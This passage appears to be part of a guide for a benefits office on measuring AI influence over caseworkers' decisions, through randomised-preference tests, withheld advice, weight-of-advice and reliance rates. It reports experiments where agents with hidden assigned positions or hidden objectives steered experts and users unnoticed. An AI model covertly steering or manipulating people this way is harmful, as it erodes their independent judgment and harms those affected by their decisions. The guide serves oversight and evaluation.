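For each of these choices and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, none of the analysts suspected that the agent's position was assigned.

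On the four analytical choices, the analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The paper also expresses this as a 72-point effect. For example, if 93% of analysts chose yield per hectare when the agent favoured it and 21% did when the agent favoured the alternative, the difference would be 72 points. The agent's advice would then have been followed by 93% of the first group and 79% of the second, which averages 86%.

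The agent stated its side before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when it disagreed than when it agreed. Some of those positions may have been tentative remarks, which are easier to give up than an answer locked into a form.

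The agent's lean had a weaker effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend an option if the agent favoured it, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The lean also made them 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this result was even less certain. The four earlier choices seem to have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned sides on those choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

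Analyses done with the agent also had fewer serious flaws and took less time. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, puts the share with serious flaws in method or code at 6% with the agent and 55% without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. But only 11 people worked without the agent, and the researchers had not randomly assigned them to do so, so they may have differed in skill or motivation. With so few people, the true share without the agent could easily be anywhere from 28% to 79%. Even so, the comparison is a reminder that a model can reduce mistakes and still determine choices that have no single right answer.

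The trial has limits that matter for a benefits office. It used one task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience. Caseworkers know their own rules, so they may be harder to sway. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, but this is of little concern given an effect as large as 72 points. Like the Pakistani trial, this one did not compare the model's advice with advice from a person.

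### Asking reviewers for their reasons

When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Poor memory probably doesn't explain this, because they recalled most of their decisions accurately. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and those who had followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest.

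Someone who repeats the model's argument may have given in without thinking, found the argument convincing, or reached the same conclusion alone. The trial could not distinguish analysts who were persuaded from those who simply went along. An office that reads written reasons has the same difficulty, because the reasons look alike in all three cases. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

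Asking people whether the advice was useful doesn't show how far it moved their decision either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult an AI advisor about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Two of the three advisors had a hidden objective of promoting a worse option. In the financial scenarios, these two shifted preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points, yet 87% and 79% of participants called them helpful. Conversely, in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred the AI's advice to a person's but donated about the same amount as people who had received no advice.

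It is more useful to ask what the caseworker would have had to believe to decide differently. Turner wants to be able to explain how an analysis's conclusions would change under the alternatives. A caseworker who can't say what the twelve-month average would have given, or why it was less suitable, probably never considered it. But a good answer is only weak evidence of independence, because a caseworker who can explain the alternative may still have followed the model.

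### Randomising what the model favours

An office can run its own version of the trial on simulated claims. Senior caseworkers build the claims from closed files and confirm that each offers two defensible options. For each caseworker, software picks at random which option the model supports, and the model argues for it without misstating any facts. The office then compares how often caseworkers choose an option when the model supports it with how often they choose it when the model supports the other one.

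Suppose caseworkers make 80 decisions about the averaging period, and the model recommends three months in 40 of them and twelve months in the other 40. If caseworkers choose three months in 32 of the 40 claims where the model recommends it and in 14 of the 40 where it recommends twelve, the effect is 80% − 35%, or 45 points (95% confidence interval about 26 to 64). An agreement rate from ordinary work couldn't measure this effect, because if nearly all caseworkers already prefer three months and the model recommends it too, they will agree on almost every claim even if the model has no influence. The coin flip removes that problem because it makes the model recommend the option people don't already prefer half of the time.

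Detecting a 20-point effect takes about 95 decisions with the model on each side, and detecting a 10-point effect takes nearly 400, according to the formula used for planted errors. The test should use only simulated claims, because randomly assigned advice on a real claim would change what a household receives.

The office should also find out which options its model favours when it isn't assigned a position. In a test by Herdağdelen and colleagues, an agent without an assigned position chose the same set of five options in 91% of runs. Caseworkers with different habits will choose three months for some households and twelve for others, but a model with a fixed preference pushes every decision in the same direction. The researchers warn that many teams using the same model could produce a false consensus. Agreement between two caseworkers who both consulted the model is therefore weaker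 evidence that they are right than agreement reached without it.

KIberblick reports that the agent influenced decisions by "making the case for only one option", and seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. The researchers suggest that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. They also want software to make each choice visible as the work goes on, and organisations to decide which choices need a person's own judgment and allow time for them. They did not test these remedies. An office could test one by having the model state its preference only after giving the best argument for the other option, and checking whether the 45-point effect shrinks.

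### Withholding advice on live claims

People may behave differently in an exercise, so the office also needs a measure from real work. It can hide the model's advice on a random 5% of live claims, or 50 of 1,000 a week. The model still produces an answer, which the software stores, as Penda's software did for clinicians without AI Consult. The software reveals that answer only after the caseworker records a decision. The household still benefits because the two are compared before the letter goes out, but the office uses the decision recorded before the reveal as its measure.

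After eight weeks, the office has 400 claims that caseworkers decided without seeing the model's advice. Suppose they agree with the model on 81% of these claims and on 97% of the claims where they saw the advice. Because software chose the claims at random, we can attribute the difference to seeing the advice, which raised agreement by about 16 percentage points (with a margin of error of roughly 4 points).

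The office still needs to know whether that effect improves decisions. An expert could work out the correct award for the 400 claims with hidden advice and for another 400 with visible advice. If caseworkers were right on 85% of the first group and 91% of the second, the advice raised accuracy by six percentage points, with an interval from about 1.5 to 10.5. If accuracy is the same in both groups, the advice is changing decisions without improving them. At 15 minutes a claim, this audit takes 200 hours, or 25 hours a week.

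Caseworkers will notice when the advice is hidden and may take extra care with those claims. They also see the model's advice on the other 95% of claims, so they may have started to decide as it does or lost practice at judging claims alone. Their decisions on the hidden claims show what they would decide today without advice, which may differ from what they would have decided if the office had never bought the model. To learn that, the office has to run the model for a few weeks before launch without showing caseworkers its advice, and compare its answers with their decisions.

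### Comparing first and final answers

If caseworkers give a first answer before seeing the model's, the office can measure how far each one moves. The usual measure for numerical answers is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A caseworker who starts at $350, sees the model's $412 and settles on $390 has moved $40 of the $62 between the two answers, so the weight is 40/62, or about 0.65. A weight of 0 means the caseworker did not move, 1 means they adopted the model's answer, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

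People typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues summarise. General practitioners in a study of AI-assisted cancer risk estimates averaged about 0.54. Neither figure is a target, because the right weight depends on who is more accurate. If the person's errors and the model's are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is

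(person's error variance) / (person's error variance + model's error variance)

If the person's and the model's estimates are equally good, the best weight for the model's advice is 0.5. If the person's typical error is twice the model's, its variance is four times as large, and the best weight is 4/5, or 0.8. Another approach is to compare the model's influence with that of a source of known quality. DIW Berlin's _KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest_ (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI diagnosis persuaded 372 Danish general practitioners less than an equivalent rapid test did. That suggests they gave the AI too little weight relative to the test.

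The measure is unreliable when the caseworker's first answer is close to the model's advice. If the caseworker first answers $410 and the model advises $412, a final answer of $414 gives a weight of 2, and $408 gives −1. If the first answer equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. Researchers often exclude cases with small gaps and cut off values below 0 or above 1, but the cutoffs can hide strong reactions. The choice of method changes the result. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found an average weight of 0.44 for a human expert's advice after excluding small gaps and cutting off extreme values. A pooled estimate, in which larger gaps counted for more, was 0.55.

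An average also hides differences between people. If half of the caseworkers ignore the model and the other half copy it, the average weight is 0.5, the same as if everyone had sensibly compromised. Compromise also makes no sense for many claims. When the $62 difference comes from a childcare deduction that either applies or doesn't, $390 is wrong whichever side is right. The office should use the weight of advice for real estimates, such as a seasonal worker's income next year, and count switches for everything else.

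### Following good advice and resisting bad

Giving the model's advice a high weight helps only when the advice is correct, so the office has to separate those cases from the ones where it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *appropriate reliance* as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

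*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calculates two rates from the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right. The first is how often the person switched to the AI's answer when the AI was right. The second is how often the person kept their own answer when they were right.

Suppose caseworkers deciding alone are right on 85% of 1,000 yes-or-no eligibility decisions, the model is right on 92%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 782 decisions and both are wrong on 12. Only the model is right on 138, and only the caseworker is right on 68. The caseworkers' accuracy with the model's advice depends on how they resolve those 206 disagreements.

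| What caseworkers do | Switch when the model is right | Keep their answer when the model is wrong | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the model | 0% | 100% | 850 |
| Switch half of the time, at random | 50% | 50% | 885 |
| Always follow the model | 100% | 0% | 920 |
| Tell good advice from bad fairly well | 80% | 71% | 940 |

In the first three rows, the two rates add up to 100%, as happens when people can't tell good advice from bad. Only a total above 100% shows discernment. Berger and colleagues found rates of 34% and 80%, which add up to 114%, so people showed some discernment despite their reluctance to switch.

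These rates leave out claims where the caseworker and the model agreed at first, although the caseworker can still abandon a correct answer on those claims. The office can calculate the rates only for planted or audited claims, because someone has to know the right answer. The rates don't apply to choices between two defensible options, so there the office has to randomise which option the model favours to measure the model's influence.

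### What routine records can prove

Most offices already record how often reviewers agree with the model, how long they take and what they change. These records take little effort to collect and can occasionally rule something out.

For yes-or-no decisions with independent errors, a reviewer and a model agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the reviewer alone is right 85% of the time and the model 92%, the expected agreement is

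0.85 × 0.92 + 0.15 × 0.08 = 0.794

or about 79%. If the log shows 98%, something has to explain the other 19 points. Part of the explanation could be easy cases. Suppose 70% of the claims are so simple that the reviewer and model always get them right, and their errors on the other 30% are independent. With the same overall accuracy, they would agree 85% of the time. More overlap between their errors would raise the figure further, but only up to a point. The reviewer is wrong on 15% of claims and the model on 8%, so even if the reviewer made every one of the model's mistakes, they would still disagree on the other 7%. Agreement can't exceed 93% without influence, provided the two accuracies are right for these claims.

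If agreement is 98%, either the office's accuracy figures are wrong or reviewers are following the model. Following it may not be bad, because a reviewer who differs from a 92% accurate model on only 2% of claims must be right on at least 90%, compared with 85% when working alone. Agreement below 93% doesn't prove that reviewers are judging independently, because a reviewer who overrules the model at random could also produce it.

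A short approval time can show that a proper review did not happen. Nobody can open a pay slip and a rental agreement in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on an average denial. A long approval time proves little, since the file may have been open during lunch. Time spent working also doesn't rule out deference, as the analysts in the Anthropic trial followed the agent after working on the problem for about an hour. Checking whether approval time varies with difficulty is more informative. A caseworker who spends 40 seconds on both a two-page renewal and a 30-page file is probably not reading the longer one.

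Another option is to judge review time by its results. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a team of programmers that tries to minimize human review time without increasing incidents or reverted changes. A benefits office could use successful appeals and errors found in audits in the same way. But appeals miss many mistakes, as at Cigna, and neither measure would show that the model's advice had determined the choice between two defensible options.

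An office should count edits to the award or the reasons separately from edits to tone, because the physicians who reviewed patient messages often changed the wording and left the dangerous error in place. A draft may also go unedited because it was correct.

The **override rate**, the share of drafts whose outcome the reviewer changes, can set an upper limit on the catch rate. If audits show that the model is wrong on 8% of claims and reviewers change the outcome on 2%, they catch at most a quarter of its errors. But reviewers who change 8% of outcomes might be correcting every error or making correct drafts wrong, so disagreement is weak evidence of real review, even where the law counts it as evidence.

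### A minimal test programme

An office that handles 1,000 claims a week could do a four-week silent run before launch. It would audit 400 randomly chosen claims from that run to measure how accurate the caseworkers and the model are separately, and how often they agree when the model's advice can't influence the caseworkers. After launch, a few tests would cover the main risks. The thresholds below are suggested starting points, since no study has established the right ones.

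| Test | Size | Threshold | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 100 faulty and 100 correct drafts over five weeks | Catch rate below 50% for any kind of error | Give reviewers more time or a checklist for that kind |
| Randomised preference, on simulated claims | 100 decisions with the model on each side, twice a year | Effect of 25 points or more | Have the model argue for both options, then test again |
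| Withheld advice, on live claims | 50 claims a week for eight weeks, with an audit | Agreement rises by more than 10 points with advice, but accuracy does not rise | Stop showing the advice on that type of claim until the cause is clear |
| First and final answers, where the office has both | 100 audited disagreements | The two reliance rates add up to less than 120% | Show reviewers the evidence behind each answer |
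| Routine records | Every week | Approvals too fast to open the file, or overrides below half of the model's error rate | Re-examine 50 of the claims |

Some of these thresholds allow for chance. With 100 decisions on each side, an observed effect of 25 points has an interval from about 12 to 38, so the true effect is very probably large enough to matter. With 100 audited disagreements, the sum of the two reliance rates is uncertain by about 20 points, so a sum below 120% could come from caseworkers who can't tell good advice from bad. As with planted errors, repeated decisions by the same caseworkers make the real intervals somewhat wider.

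The office should set its thresholds before it sees any results, because managers can explain away almost any number afterwards. An office too small to run all five tests could start with the planted-error test if most of its claims have one right answer, or with the randomised preference test if many depend on judgment. After a model update, the office should repeat the silent check of which options the model favours, since the new version may favour different ones.
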